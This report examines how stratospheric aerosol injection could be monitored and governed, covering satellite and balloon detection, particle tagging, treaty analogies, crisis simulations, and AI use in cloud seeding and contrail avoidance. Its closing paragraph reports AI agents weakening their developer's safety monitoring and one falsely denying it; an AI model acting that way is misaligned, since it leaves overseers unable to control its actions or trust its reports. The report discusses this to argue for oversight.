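The most precise satellite instruments measure how much sunlight the particles block as the sun rises and sets behind the edge of the atmosphere. One of them, SAGE III on the International Space Station, does this only about 30 times a day. NASA (2026) was still using it to measure stratospheric particles in July. Limb profilers, which measure sunlight scattered at the edge of the atmosphere, cover much more of the globe but are less sensitive. Lidars, which fire laser pulses from the ground or orbit, can detect thin layers.

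Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026) write in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* that none of these instruments can identify what the particles are made of. Some infrared satellites can identify sulphate, but they point straight down and cannot measure its altitude well.

Balloons can sample the particles directly. *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, 2024) describes the agency's balloon network, which has launch sites in places such as Lauder, New Zealand. Each balloon carries a particle counter about the size of a lunchbox, which can detect releases too small for satellites to see, but only if the balloon passes through air containing the released particles.

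Sellitto and colleagues also tested a proposed infrared instrument called CAIRT on simulated releases of a few tonnes to tens of tonnes of sulphur dioxide. It would have detected them within hours to days. Several members of the team had worked on CAIRT, so they had an interest in the result. The European Space Agency decided not to build the instrument.

Another approach is to look for the operation itself. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) find in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* that satellites already tracking sulphur from ground sources could detect fresh plumes, and that people would notice the aircraft.

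| Release | Could outsiders detect it? | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| A few tonnes to tens of tonnes of sulphur dioxide | Not with existing satellites | Sellitto and colleagues |
| 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year, first month | Probably not, because natural variation would hide it | Lange and colleagues |
| 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year, once the layer is steady | Yes, at all the latitudes they studied | Lange and colleagues |
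| Enough to change another country's climate | Yes, long before the climate changed | Smith and colleagues |

The first two rows differ widely. Lange and colleagues tested nothing below 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year, so satellites might detect smaller amounts. But they took their estimate of natural variation from 2002 to 2004, when the stratosphere was quiet, and detection could be harder when it is disturbed, as it was badly by smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 and by the eruption of the Hunga volcano in 2022. A government could therefore try to hide a programme by starting it just after an eruption.

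Anyone releasing aerosol secretly would have to hide the flights. A million tonnes of sulphur a year makes 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which at 15 tonnes a flight means about 365 flights a day. Smith and colleagues are therefore probably right that nobody could secretly change the climate for long. They agree, though, that small experiments could easily stay secret. Reflective still lists the smallest detectable injection, for each place and time of year, as a question for future research.

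### Satellites near the end of their lives

Several of the satellites that monitor the stratosphere are old. Sweden's Odin stopped working in April after 25 years, according to CEOS (2026), an international committee of space agencies. NOAA (2026) has tentative plans to retire Suomi NPP, which was launched in 2011 and carries a limb profiler. In August, NOAA (2026) was still waiting to approve that profiler's data for routine use after an outage.

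NASA's Aura satellite has measured stratospheric gases since 2004, and its future depends on money as well as engineering. SatNews' *NASA Shutters ‘The Earth Observer’ Publication; EOS Flagships Face 2026 Retirement* (2025) reported that NASA might retire it as early as the end of this year. But in September NASA (2026) described Aura as healthy and expected it to have enough power until about mid-2028, perhaps longer.

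Salawitch, Smith and colleagues warn in *The Imminent Data Desert* (2025) that the world is about to lose most of its measurements of stratospheric chemistry. They expect ozone and particle measurements to continue, mainly from newer limb profilers and SAGE III, though SAGE III is on the space station, whose future after 2030 is uncertain. The biggest losses will be in measurements of chlorine compounds, water vapour and the gases scientists use to track how stratospheric air moves. Governments could therefore probably still detect an aerosol layer, but would find it harder to explain any damage it did to the ozone.

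New satellites take more than five years to become operational after the first large-scale funding, according to Reflective's *Satellite Observational Infrastructure*, although a successor to Aura's main instrument could be working in three and a half. Reflective's *Maintaining continuity in monitoring capabilities for the stratospheric processes and climate effects* explains that even a gap of a few months in measurements makes trends harder to detect. Reflective also wants at least three years of baseline measurements before anyone runs an outdoor experiment on how aerosols spread. The White House has proposed cutting NOAA's main operating budget by about a third for 2027, according to Balanced Weather's *White House releases FY27 budget*, though Congress could refuse.

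American agencies own or help to run many of these instruments. If the United States ran an aerosol programme, its government would control much of the evidence about it. Other countries have satellites too, and in April China launched Daqi-2, which monitors aerosols among other things. But independent monitoring would need several governments to keep paying for their own instruments.

### An agreed range and a tag in every batch

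Three of the four people who wrote the May proposal, Roby Yahav, Amyad Spector and Doron Kushnir, work for Stardust. The fourth, Matthew Waxman, is a law professor at Columbia University who advises the company. They want governments to develop the measuring tools well before any deployment. They returned to the subject on 3 December in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026).

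Their first idea is an agreed range for the aerosol layer's forcing. The range could vary by place and time, and any country with suitable instruments could check whether the programme stayed within it. Yahav and colleagues estimate that instruments are accurate to about 5 per cent. If the range were −0.9 to −1.1 watts per square metre, a true value of −1.15 might read as −1.09. An operator could therefore slightly exceed the limit without anybody being able to prove it, but could not double the cooling unnoticed.

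A limit on forcing also has an advantage over a limit on tonnes, because two governments could agree on the same tonnage and expect very different amounts of cooling. Lange and colleagues estimate that 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year produces a forcing of about 0.3 watts per square metre, while de Bolle and Kolemen's figures imply about 0.8.

The second idea is to tag the particles. Each batch would contain harmless trace elements or isotopes in proportions that serve as a public code. Twenty markers, each at one of ten levels, would give 10²⁰ possible codes. A programme that released 5 million tonnes a year in 10-tonne batches would need only 500,000 codes a year. The particles would also carry a second signature from the factory, known only to the coordinating authority and approved laboratories, which could use it to detect particles with a copied public code.

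All the measurements would go into a public database. The group proposes four phases of testing, and each would begin only when the previous one had met set criteria:

1. Researchers release minuscule amounts to test the particles, tags and instruments.
2. Two or three countries release small amounts and try to identify one another's particles in air samples.
3. More countries join and practise setting limits and handling breaches. One of them deliberately breaks its limit by an amount it has announced beforehand.
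4. Governments or international bodies run a pilot that may be large enough to affect the climate.

The order is sensible, but the exercise in phase 3 is too easy. Inspectors who know the size of a breach know what to look for, so a fairer test would keep the size secret from them. The releases in phase 3 are also meant to be too small to have a detectable effect on the climate, but that does not make them harmless. The first outdoor release, however small, would raise the objection that the Saami Council made to SCoPEx.

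Some of the work needs no release at all. Governments could test their instruments and share their data during the next volcanic eruption.

### Plain sulphate has no tag

Tags can identify only material that somebody has declared. Yahav and colleagues suggest treating any particle without a recognised tag as suspect. This might work for manufactured silica spheres, but the stratosphere always contains some natural sulphate, and a country that released plain sulphur dioxide would add to it. Instruments might detect the excess, but the particles would have no tag identifying who released them.

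The group accepts that if a small secret programme released untagged particles, investigators could narrow the list of suspects but not identify who was responsible, so they would then need intelligence or diplomacy. They would have the same difficulty if a member of the agreement released its permitted amount with tags and some extra sulphate without them.

Cheats would also save money by not using the group's particles. The group estimates that these would cost around $100 billion a year for a forcing of 2.5 watts per square metre, which would offset very roughly 1.5 to 2 °C of warming. Per degree, that is about three times Wake Smith's estimate for a full-scale programme.

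Reading the tags could be difficult too. A silica sphere half a micrometre across contains a little over a billion silicon atoms, so a marker at one part per million would amount to only about a thousand atoms. Winds would mix many batches together, so a laboratory that analysed a whole sample at once would get a blend of their codes. It would probably have to read the particles one by one. The first two phases are supposed to establish whether this works.

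Stardust would benefit from a rule that required tags, because it would exclude plain sulphate, which anyone can use, and create a market for manufactured particles like its own. The proposal openly says that its approach suits such particles better than sulphur dioxide. Tagging could still help members of an agreement share costs and check one another's contributions, but governments could adopt the forcing range and the public database without requiring tags. If they used sulphate, they would have to set the limit for the whole layer, because after an eruption nobody could easily separate the volcano's sulphate from the programme's.

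The forcing range also has a weakness. If a country complained that too much injection had caused a drought, investigators under the proposal would first check whether the forcing had exceeded the agreed range. If it had not, the complaint would fail even if the drought was real. This would discourage false claims, but it would also leave a country with no remedy if a programme harmed it without breaking the rules. Compensation for such harm would need a separate agreement that did not require proof of a breach.

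### Nuclear material, CFCs, ships and bomb tests

Yahav and colleagues compare their plan with several older systems, including the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer by limiting how much of certain chemicals each country makes and uses. The protocol limits these amounts because they are easier to check than the thickness of the ozone layer. Governments report their own figures, which others compare with trade records and measurements of the air.

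In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for years, although governments reported almost no production. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China using a network of instruments and a good knowledge of the winds, even though nobody had tagged the gas. Sulphate would be harder to trace because it also has natural sources.

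Registers are less reliable without independent measurements. Countries often register their satellites with the United Nations late and describe them vaguely. The American register of weather modification also relies on operators' own reports, and GAO, the congressional audit office, called for stronger oversight in *Weather Modification* (2026) to make the register reliable.

Yahav and colleagues think the closest comparison is with nuclear safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use identifiers, seals and visits to track the nuclear material that governments declare. They have had much more trouble with undeclared material, usually because governments kept them out of suspect sites. The group thinks aerosols would be easier to monitor because no country can close the stratosphere to inspectors. This is true of finding the particles, but while a secret nuclear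 plant has a known owner once it is found, finding a sulphate cloud that has spread around the world does not show who released it.

Ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity to prevent collisions. Officials now also use the signals to catch illegal fishing and pollution, but crews who want to evade the rules switch their transponders off. The group points out that nobody could switch off a tag inside a particle, but a country that used sulphate would not have to include one.

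The network that checks compliance with the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty is the best model for measuring aerosols. Its more than 300 stations monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It does not rely on countries to declare their tests, and every country that has signed the treaty can receive the raw data.

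Yet the treaty is still not in force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. They include the United States and China, the two best able to sustain a large aerosol programme. The network also did not stop North Korea from testing. Yahav and colleagues rightly conclude that good measurements are not enough to produce a binding agreement. But governments built the network and shared its data without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and they could do the same for the stratosphere.

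### Checking an AI operator

People should judge an AI operator by the aerosol layer and its forcing, using measurements that the AI neither collects nor edits. Other governments should receive the raw data at the same time as the AI, so that someone might notice a faulty reading like the biased thermometer's. But inspectors cannot detect a software update or a changed objective from these measurements until it alters the injections. A new rule for responding to eruptions, for example, might have no effect until a volcano erupted. Inspectors should therefore keep their own copy of the approved software, run it on the independent measurements and compare its orders with the actual flights. They should also test any update on simulated eruptions and sensor failures before the operator installs it.

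## Three crisis simulations that ended without agreement

Good measurements can settle a dispute only if governments accept them and care about the answer. Danielle Young, who studies international relations at the University of Leeds, led three crisis simulations that give some idea of how governments might behave. In each simulation, people playing governments negotiated over aerosol injection for two days, but they never agreed on how to govern it.

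### How the simulations worked

The simulations were part of SAFEGEOGOV, a project on governing SRM when countries distrust one another. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, leads the project. According to its *Introducing SAFEGEOGOV*, the project aims to produce scenarios and options rather than a single blueprint. The funding comes from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. The University of Leeds' *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies* puts the cost of Young's part at £462,000, less than 1 per cent of the programme's budget.

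The 35 players were academics, policy experts, practitioners and members of civil society groups from several countries, according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026). They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines, in a setting that copied today's geopolitical tensions. If nobody played twice, the simulations averaged about a dozen players each.

The organisers kept the rules loose on purpose. Young's team describe the method in BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a summary of their session at a British conference on international relations. The players worked out together what was at stake, and relations between them changed as the talks went on. In many war games, by contrast, the rules and relationships are fixed and the players try to win or to find the best solution. Nobody pushed Young's players towards a treaty, because the researchers wanted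 to find where governance fails.

Climate modellers looking for the best way to use aerosols usually assume that countries will cooperate for at least a century. In *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, Möller and Young (2026) say they think it more realistic to start from rivalry. They note that at hearings on geoengineering, members of the US Congress have often asked whether rival powers were working on it rather than whether it would help against climate change.

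### Where the talks broke down

ARIA reports that strategic competition and state sovereignty drove the negotiations, not concern about the climate. States also used the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their domestic experiments from outside control.

Suppose a draft agreement forbids deployment but allows research, and one country plans injections as large as Stardust's proposed pilot phases. If that country considers the plan research and its neighbour considers it deployment, both could sign the agreement and still disagree about whether the first country had broken it. A size limit agreed in advance would prevent this dispute, which is probably why a country with a programme would resist one.

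The players often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on, and misinformation went unchecked and made agreement harder. Bringing scientists in sooner would solve only part of this problem. Möller and Young cite studies of the Covid pandemic, when governments did consult scientists but could "shop around" among advisers who disagreed until they found support for what they already wanted to do.

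Countries that could not produce, interpret and verify evidence were unable to take part as equals. Suppose a government with an aerosol programme tells Ghana that the injections will bring more rain. Ghana's negotiators would need to know that climate models disagree about rainfall in West Africa, and they would need researchers who could judge which model is more reliable there. Later, they would need their own rainfall records and access to satellite data to check whether the rain had increased. Without these, they could only take the other government's word or refuse on principle.

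Expertise also matters to countries that oppose geoengineering. Trish Lavery, who led the project's work on future scenarios, told ARIA that even then "you might want to know what it means if it's done to you". Her report, the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), similarly concludes that states without technical expertise may bargain from a weaker position, whether they want to prevent deployment or allow it.

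The simulations did suggest that countries could start by cooperating on shared principles for research, investment in scientific capability and better monitoring. Monitoring looks the most promising. Lavery's report calls it "position-neutral" because every country has reason to want to know who is doing what in the atmosphere. Research is harder to treat as neutral because some governments fear it makes the technology respectable.

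### Four versions of 2036

Lavery's team based their scenarios on more than 100 interviews and on workshops with a further 130 people. Separately, 22 experts used software to identify the factors likely to matter most. The team set the scenarios in 2036 to show policymakers that they could face a decision about aerosols during their own careers, not to predict what will happen. *Strategic foresight on climate-changed futures* (Lavery and Scharf, 2025) describes a plan to use the scenarios afterwards to look for forms of governance that would be both effective and socially legitimate.

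The report's workshop guide includes a robustness-testing exercise, in which officials ask whether an arrangement would hold up in each scenario. Today's arrangements do badly on a quick version of that test.

| Scenario in 2036 | What exists today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An international agreement on restraint comes under pressure | The 2010 moratorium | It is not binding, and nobody checks compliance |
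| A company prepares a large outdoor test | National laws | In the United States, no federal agency has clear authority |
| Misinformation threatens to destabilise an Arctic research programme | Consultation run by researchers | Harvard's began after the team had made its main choices |
| One country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify it | A complaint to the UN Security Council under ENMOD | The treaty covers only hostile use, and five countries have a veto |

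The experts found that deployment would be defensible only alongside much faster emissions cuts and a credible way to end it. Yet the scenarios assume that emissions in 2036 are not far off their present path, which is why aerosols are still being considered. Governments would therefore be most tempted to use aerosols when doing so was hardest to defend. Estrada and colleagues found much the same in their economic model.

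### An accusation that nobody can verify

The fourth scenario is the hardest for the monitoring systems in the previous section because the country is accused only of preparing to release particles, and satellites and balloons can't detect particles until they are released. Investigators would have to look for orders for high-altitude aircraft, work on airbases and purchases of sulphur, all of which can have innocent explanations. An innocent country would also struggle to prove that it was not planning a release, and it might refuse to admit inspectors to a military airfield for unrelated reasons.

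Even a good intelligence agency could raise more false alarms than real ones. In an invented example, 5 per cent of the countries under suspicion are really preparing a programme. The agency identifies 90 per cent of those and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the innocent ones:

chance that an accusation is true = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

If a second agency with the same accuracy independently reached the same conclusion, the chance would rise to 81 per cent. If it had reused the first agency's data, its agreement would add almost no evidence. A country that can't investigate for itself has to decide whom to believe when the odds may be two to one that the accuser is wrong.

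A false accusation could still cause a crisis. Many geoengineering researchers say aerosols cannot be a weapon because nobody can aim them at one country. Möller and Young reply that a government can coerce others just by threatening to use or withhold a powerful technology. They cite interviews in which national security professionals compared SRM to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Young told the Land and Climate Review that scientists plan for international rules, while officials and military planners are more likely to think about weapons and power struggles. A government that thinks this way might respond to a rumoured programme by starting its own.

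Möller and Young recall a false alarm from 1983, when Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the warning, correctly judged it to be a malfunction and did not pass it on. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm. Möller and Young conclude that luck and intuition prevented a war, and that governments should not assume their rivals will always act sensibly.

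Governments would have much more time to think in a crisis over aerosols than Petrov, who had minutes. A country would need years to build a large fleet and many months to build up the aerosol layer. But governments would have to arrange beforehand how to use that time. Möller and Young cite the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a simple safeguard. A hotline lets the accused government answer quickly, but the accuser would also need a way to check the answer, such as an agreed right to visit airfields.

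### What three simulations can show

Exercises like these are useful before anyone drafts an agreement because they reveal how talks can fail. Players exploited the vague meaning of "research" within two days, and professional diplomats would surely do the same.

Three simulations say very little about how often real talks would fail. If groups like these reached agreement half the time, three failures in a row would still happen one time in eight. Even if they usually agreed, with a 63 per cent chance each time, three failures would happen about 5 per cent of the time:

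(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

This calculation also treats the three as independent, although the same team designed them all.

In an earlier exercise described by Dove, Horton and Ricke (2021), eight groups worked through four imagined futures, with two groups on each. This helps separate the effects of the scenario from those of the players. If two groups reach different outcomes from the same starting point, the scenario alone can't explain the difference. But two groups per future is a very small number, and the two that considered "the Middle Powers Roar" had only 15 members in total.

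The choice of players also matters. They came from a network the researchers had put together and were presumably interested enough in the subject to give up two days. An academic playing a foreign minister has no voters to face and loses nothing if the talks collapse. That could make the player too stubborn or too willing to compromise, and it is hard to say which. Real governments would also have much longer to bargain than the players did, as was true of the laboratory game on cooling.

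The result about sovereignty and competition needs the most caution, because the organisers had largely expected it. Leeds described the work in advance as a study of "competitive or non-cooperative mindsets". *Using strategic foresight to bridge the SRM science-diplomacy divide* (Scharf and Lavery, 2025), by the wider project's team, had already said that geopolitics would shape decisions about SRM. The players then received red lines and a tense world to negotiate in, so it would have been surprising if they had talked mainly about the climate. The failure at the UN Environment Assembly is better evidence that agreement is difficult, since real governments there could not even agree to set up an expert group.

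The other results are harder to attribute to the design of the simulations. For example, the players ignored the scientists without the organisers making them do so, even though some of the players were academics themselves.

ARIA also has an interest in how people read the results. Mark Symes, who directs its climate cooling programme, concluded that the world needs independent research, monitoring and expertise spread across many countries. He may well be right, but his conclusion also supports the kind of work his agency funds. To its credit, ARIA published a result that does not flatter its programme. A supporter of the Non-Use Agreement could conclude from the same three failures that nobody can govern aerosol injection, so nobody should develop it. The simulations don't show which view is right, because both sides accept that agreement would be hard.

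### Letting other countries check the AI

Governments would have similar reasons to distrust an AI that supplied the evidence or recommended an injection schedule, because a rival government or a company with a commercial interest might have built it. Publishing its data and reasoning would help only the countries with people able to check them. Before anyone relies on such a system, several countries, including poorer ones, should be able to run it, test it with their own data and compare its advice with that of models built elsewhere. They should not all check it with copies of the same AI.

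## AI in cloud seeding, contrail avoidance and weather-control research

AI already helps people change clouds, though on a far smaller scale than an aerosol programme would operate. Cloud-seeding companies use it to decide when to fly, and airlines use its forecasts to avoid making contrails, the ice trails that form behind aircraft. Researchers in Japan are studying whether algorithms could one day steer storms. The results of seeding and contrail avoidance appear within hours, so outsiders have a realistic chance of checking them.

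### Drones that look for the right cloud

Cloud seeding is an 80-year-old technology (Hernandez, 2026, *California company tests cloud seeding in Pendleton, Oregon*). Some clouds hold water that stays liquid below freezing. Silver iodide gives the water something to freeze onto, and the ice then falls as snow or rain. In slides from March, the Californian start-up Rainmaker (2026) describes seeding over mountains, where rising air forms suitable clouds. These clouds may not last long, so a good forecast is valuable.

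Rainmaker seeds clouds from drones. Its partner Atmo supplies AI forecasts that identify good conditions for seeding, and Atmo's chief executive says the drones "can act on those insights immediately". Meteorological Technology International reports that the forecasts are up to 40,000 times faster than those of traditional supercomputers. This speed helps a crew reach a cloud in time, but it isn't evidence that more rain falls. The AI picks the moment and the cloud, while people choose the region, sign the contracts and can call off a flight.

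Some governments seed clouds on a large scale. The United Arab Emirates flies hundreds of seeding missions a year and has funded research on machine-learning forecasts and autonomous drones. In 2020 China announced a plan to extend its artificial rain and snow programme to 5.5 million square kilometres, more than half the country.

Proving that seeding worked is hard because nobody can rerun the same storm without the silver iodide. This spring Rainmaker announced that it had produced 143 million gallons of water for Utah and Oregon, according to Slashdot's *Using Drones for Cloud-Seeding Can Trigger Rain, Company Claims* (2026). That is about 540,000 cubic metres, or 5 mm of rain over roughly 10 km by 11 km. Rainmaker's founder, Augustus Doricko, argues in MCJ's *Using Drones to Make Rain and Snow with Rainmaker* that better radar and carefully chosen flight paths now make it possible to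 identify human-caused snow.

There is good evidence that cloud seeding can produce snow. In SNOWIE, a 2017 experiment in Idaho, an aircraft seeded clouds while flying back and forth across the wind, and radar then showed lines of snow in the same zigzag. The researchers later estimated that three flights produced about 700,000 cubic metres of water. But a few clear successes don't show how much precipitation a whole season of seeding adds. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that estimates of the increase ranged from 0 to 20 per cent.

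None of this measures what the AI adds. To measure that, an operator would have to plan a random subset of flights with the AI forecast and the rest without it, then compare the snowfall.

### Blame for the Texas floods

In July 2025, floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people, and many people online blamed Rainmaker. The company had seeded two clouds on the afternoon of 2 July, more than 100 miles from the worst flooding, which began early on 4 July. By its own account, it had used about 70 grams of silver iodide, and the clouds disappeared within about two hours. Its meteorologists then suspended operations because the air was unusually moist.

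Meteorologists answered that seeding can't create a storm and at best gets a little more rain out of a cloud that already exists. Much of the moisture in Texas had come from the remains of a tropical storm. Their answer was convincing, but Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress from Georgia, still proposed making weather modification a felony.

Rainmaker could at least say where and when it had flown. If an AI had chosen which clouds to seed, investigators would also have wanted to know what the AI had forecast and whether anyone had overruled it.

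Alaska has since had a quieter dispute. Sify reports that state representative Sarah Vance called for cloud seeding there to stop and asked why nobody had told the state beforehand. Her complaint resembles the Saami Council's about SCoPEx, and evidence that the seeding was harmless would not address the lack of notice.

### Flying around contrails

Contrails persist where the air is cold and very humid, and some spread into thin clouds that trap heat for hours. By day they also reflect sunlight, which roughly cancels the warming, but at night they only warm. According to Michalak and Platt, about 5 per cent of flight distance produces persistent contrails, and 15 per cent of those cause 80 per cent of the warming:

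0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075

Less than 1 per cent of the distance flown causes most of the warming from contrails, and a small change in altitude is often enough to avoid it. Satellite images of contrails give an AI plenty of examples to learn from. But nobody can measure the warming from a single contrail, because that would require observing the same sky without the aircraft. Trials therefore mainly count contrails, and researchers use models to estimate the effect on the climate.

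*Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation* (Sonabend-W, Elkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early randomised trial that American Airlines and Google ran in 2023. The paper reports 44 flights, although press reports gave 70. Each aircraft flew out and back past the same humid region, and the researchers chose at random which leg would avoid it. Ten senior pilots adjusted the flights, usually by climbing later or descending earlier. People who did not know which flights were which then examined satellite images and found 11 contrails from the 22 ordinary flights and 4 from the 22 whose pilots tried to avoid them. The adjusted flights burned about 2 per cent more fuel.

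Half of the ordinary flights made no visible contrail, although two forecasting models had both predicted that one was likely. This suggests that the models produce many false alarms.

A much larger trial followed between January and May 2025, on American Airlines' night flights to Europe. In *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026) divided 2,404 flights into two groups by randomly assigning routes to one or the other every two to three weeks. An AI forecast contrails, and ordinary route-planning software weighed them against fuel and other costs, pricing the warming at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The dispatcher, who plans the flight on the ground, could accept or ignore the resulting plan.

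| Group | Flights | Share of distance with a visible contrail | Reduction, adjusted for aircraft type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrail plan offered | 1,172 | 5.9% | – |
| Contrail plan offered | 1,232 | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Dispatcher accepted the plan | 190 | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Aircraft also flew it as planned | 112 | 2.1% | 62.0% |

The 62 per cent figure is encouraging, but dispatchers chose the flights it is based on. They reported accepting fewer plans when they were busy, which may have been when the weather was bad. Sankar and colleagues therefore also compared the 112 flights with the routes they would otherwise have taken, and estimated a 49 per cent reduction.

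The 11.6 per cent comes from the randomised comparison, but the accepted plans explain only part of it:

share of plans accepted × reduction = 0.154 × 0.295 ≈ 0.05

That is about 5 per cent. The rest may be chance, since the margin of error runs from 2 to 20 per cent, or it may come from dispatchers who saw the contrail warning and adjusted ordinary plans by hand. Either way, most of the available benefit was lost because people did not take the advice. Some of their reasons were sound, such as turbulence. But the software also did not show them the contrail regions in profile, so they could not always see why it recommended a change of altitude.

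In September 2026 Google reported that more than 80 Cathay Pacific flights had followed its advice and cut contrail warming by roughly 40 per cent (Armada and Vogler, 2026, *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*). This evidence is weaker because Google made the estimate itself and describes no control group. Over half of the benefit came from one route, between Hong Kong and Singapore.

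The most ambitious trial, Operation Blue Skies, covers a whole block of airspace over the eastern North Atlantic this winter and next. Google forecasts the contrails, and air traffic controllers tell aircraft to move. About 10,000 flights should pass through on the test days, and controllers will shift 1 to 5 per cent of them by up to 2,000 feet, according to McDermott's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change* (2026). Controllers may find moving aircraft harder than dispatchers do. In German simulations, rerouting aircraft in flight reduced the airspace's capacity by 20 to 60 per cent, according to DFS's *Ways to make air transport more climate-friendly* (2026). The British trial avoids some of that difficulty by using days with less traffic.

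ATI, the institute that coordinates the British funding, says Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge will verify the results independently. This is better than leaving verification to Google, which will also track the contrails. But Marc Stettler, who speaks for Imperial's part in the trial, also worked on the 2025 trial with Google. The paper on that trial lists him under both Imperial and Contrails.org, which is also a partner in Blue Skies. His expertise is an obvious reason to include him, but a team with no stake in contrail avoidance should be able to repeat the analysis from the raw data.

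Some researchers think contrail avoidance is moving too fast. Sun and Olive (2025), in *Contrail, or not contrail, that is the question*, point out that some organisations are already close to using it operationally, although contrails are more contested than carbon emissions.

### Nudging a chaotic model

Japan's Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious long-term research, aims to control extreme wind and rain by 2050. Its scientific basis includes an experiment that Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun published in 2022. Small disturbances to the weather can grow into large ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Miyoshi and Sun asked whether a controller could use this growth to steer the weather with very little effort.

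They used three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised in 1963 as a drastic simplification of moving air:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Plotted on a graph, the solution traces two loops like the wings of a butterfly and jumps between them irregularly. The aim was to keep it on one wing. Miyoshi and Sun called their method a control simulation experiment, and it works roughly like this:

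1. One run of the equations plays the part of the real world. The controller receives only imperfect measurements of it.
2. The controller starts several forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state.
3. If any forecast crosses to the wrong wing, the controller compares it with one that stays. It scales the difference between them down to a small nudge and adds that to the "real" run.
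4. New measurements arrive, and the controller repeats the process.

When forecasts extended far enough ahead, nudges smaller than 3 per cent of the measurement error kept the system on the wing that people had chosen. The algorithm chose the timing and direction of each nudge. In 2023 Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used a similar method to reduce extreme events in a model with 40 variables.

The principle is sound, but a real weather model has many millions of variables. The controller in the 2022 experiment also used the same equations as the world it was controlling, and it could change x, y and z directly. No machine can change the wind or temperature at any place a program selects. Even a small nudge would take a lot of energy. If thermometers are accurate to 1 °C, a nudge of 3 per cent of that error means warming the air by 0.03 °C. Warming the lowest kilometre of air by that much over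 an area of 100 km by 100 km would take all the output of a large power station for about four days.

It would also be hard to prove what a controller had done. If a typhoon missed Tokyo and hit Shanghai after an intervention, Chinese investigators would have to work out where it would have gone otherwise, which may be impossible to forecast because the atmosphere is chaotic.

### What operators have to report

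In the United States, the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972 covers cloud seeding. Operators must normally notify NOAA at least ten days before starting, describe their equipment and chemicals, and keep a daily log. They must also report whether they have arranged to receive official weather warnings and whether they have safety procedures, such as rules for suspending work. The standard questions do not cover software used to choose which clouds to seed. The law also does not require operators to notify the state they are flying over, which is what Vance complained about, though some states have their own permit rules.

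A 1975 agreement commits the United States and Canada to tell each other about weather modification within 200 miles of their border, a modest rule that is easy to copy.

The American law probably does not cover contrail avoidance, because an airline avoiding contrails isn't releasing anything to change a cloud. In Europe, a separate rule has required aircraft operators to monitor climate effects other than those of carbon dioxide since January 2025, according to *Toward Sustainable Aviation*. The monitoring is meant to estimate each flight's warming, and that estimate doesn't require a record of what an AI recommended or why a dispatcher refused.

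Such a record is practical. Sankar and colleagues could separate the 1,232 plans offered from the 190 accepted and the 112 flown only because the planning system had stored each step. They had to interview dispatchers to learn why so many plans failed, so a good log should also include the reason for each refusal. Cloud-seeding companies could keep similar records and note which version of the forecasting model they used.

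### Reach and stopping

| Activity | Reach | How long one action lasts | What happens if the work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud seeding | A cloud or a river basin | Minutes to hours | The extra rain or snow ends |
| Contrail avoidance | A flight path, or the whole planet if every airline takes part | Up to about a day | The contrails return |
| Weather control, if it ever worked | A storm, with unpredictable effects elsewhere | Unknown, because the nudge grows | No new nudges, but nobody can undo the old ones |
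| Aerosol injection | The whole planet | One to two years | The masked warming returns quickly |

None of the first three carries a risk of termination shock. Contrail avoidance comes closest, because it would lower global temperature slightly for as long as airlines continued it. Smith, Grobler and colleagues (2026), in *The climate opportunities and risks of contrail avoidance*, calculate that perfect avoidance, phased in from 2035, would make the world 0.044 °C cooler in 2050 than it would otherwise be. If every airline then stopped, at most about that much warming could return, roughly an eighteenth of the 0.8 °C that the aerosol programme would mask. Ending such work could still hurt people who depend on it, such as farmers who had planned around seeded snow.

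Good results in contrail-avoidance trials would be weak evidence that an AI could run aerosol injection safely. This is because satellites can show within hours whether a flight left a contrail, while an aerosol operator might wait decades for clear evidence of the effect on rainfall in one region. The trials are a better test of the people and procedures around the AI, including whether staff understand its advice.

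Governments should use cloud seeding and contrail avoidance to practise the logging, notification and attribution that an AI-run aerosol programme would need. They could require operators to record what the AI advised and what people did, warn people downwind, and let outsiders compare the results with randomly chosen cases handled without the AI's advice. If the procedures fail, governments can halt the work that day and fix them.

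## AI agents that exceeded their instructions and the laws on their developers

Logging an AI's advice helps only if the AI cannot interfere with the log. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported. OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent about finishing their work, but it had no satisfying explanation.

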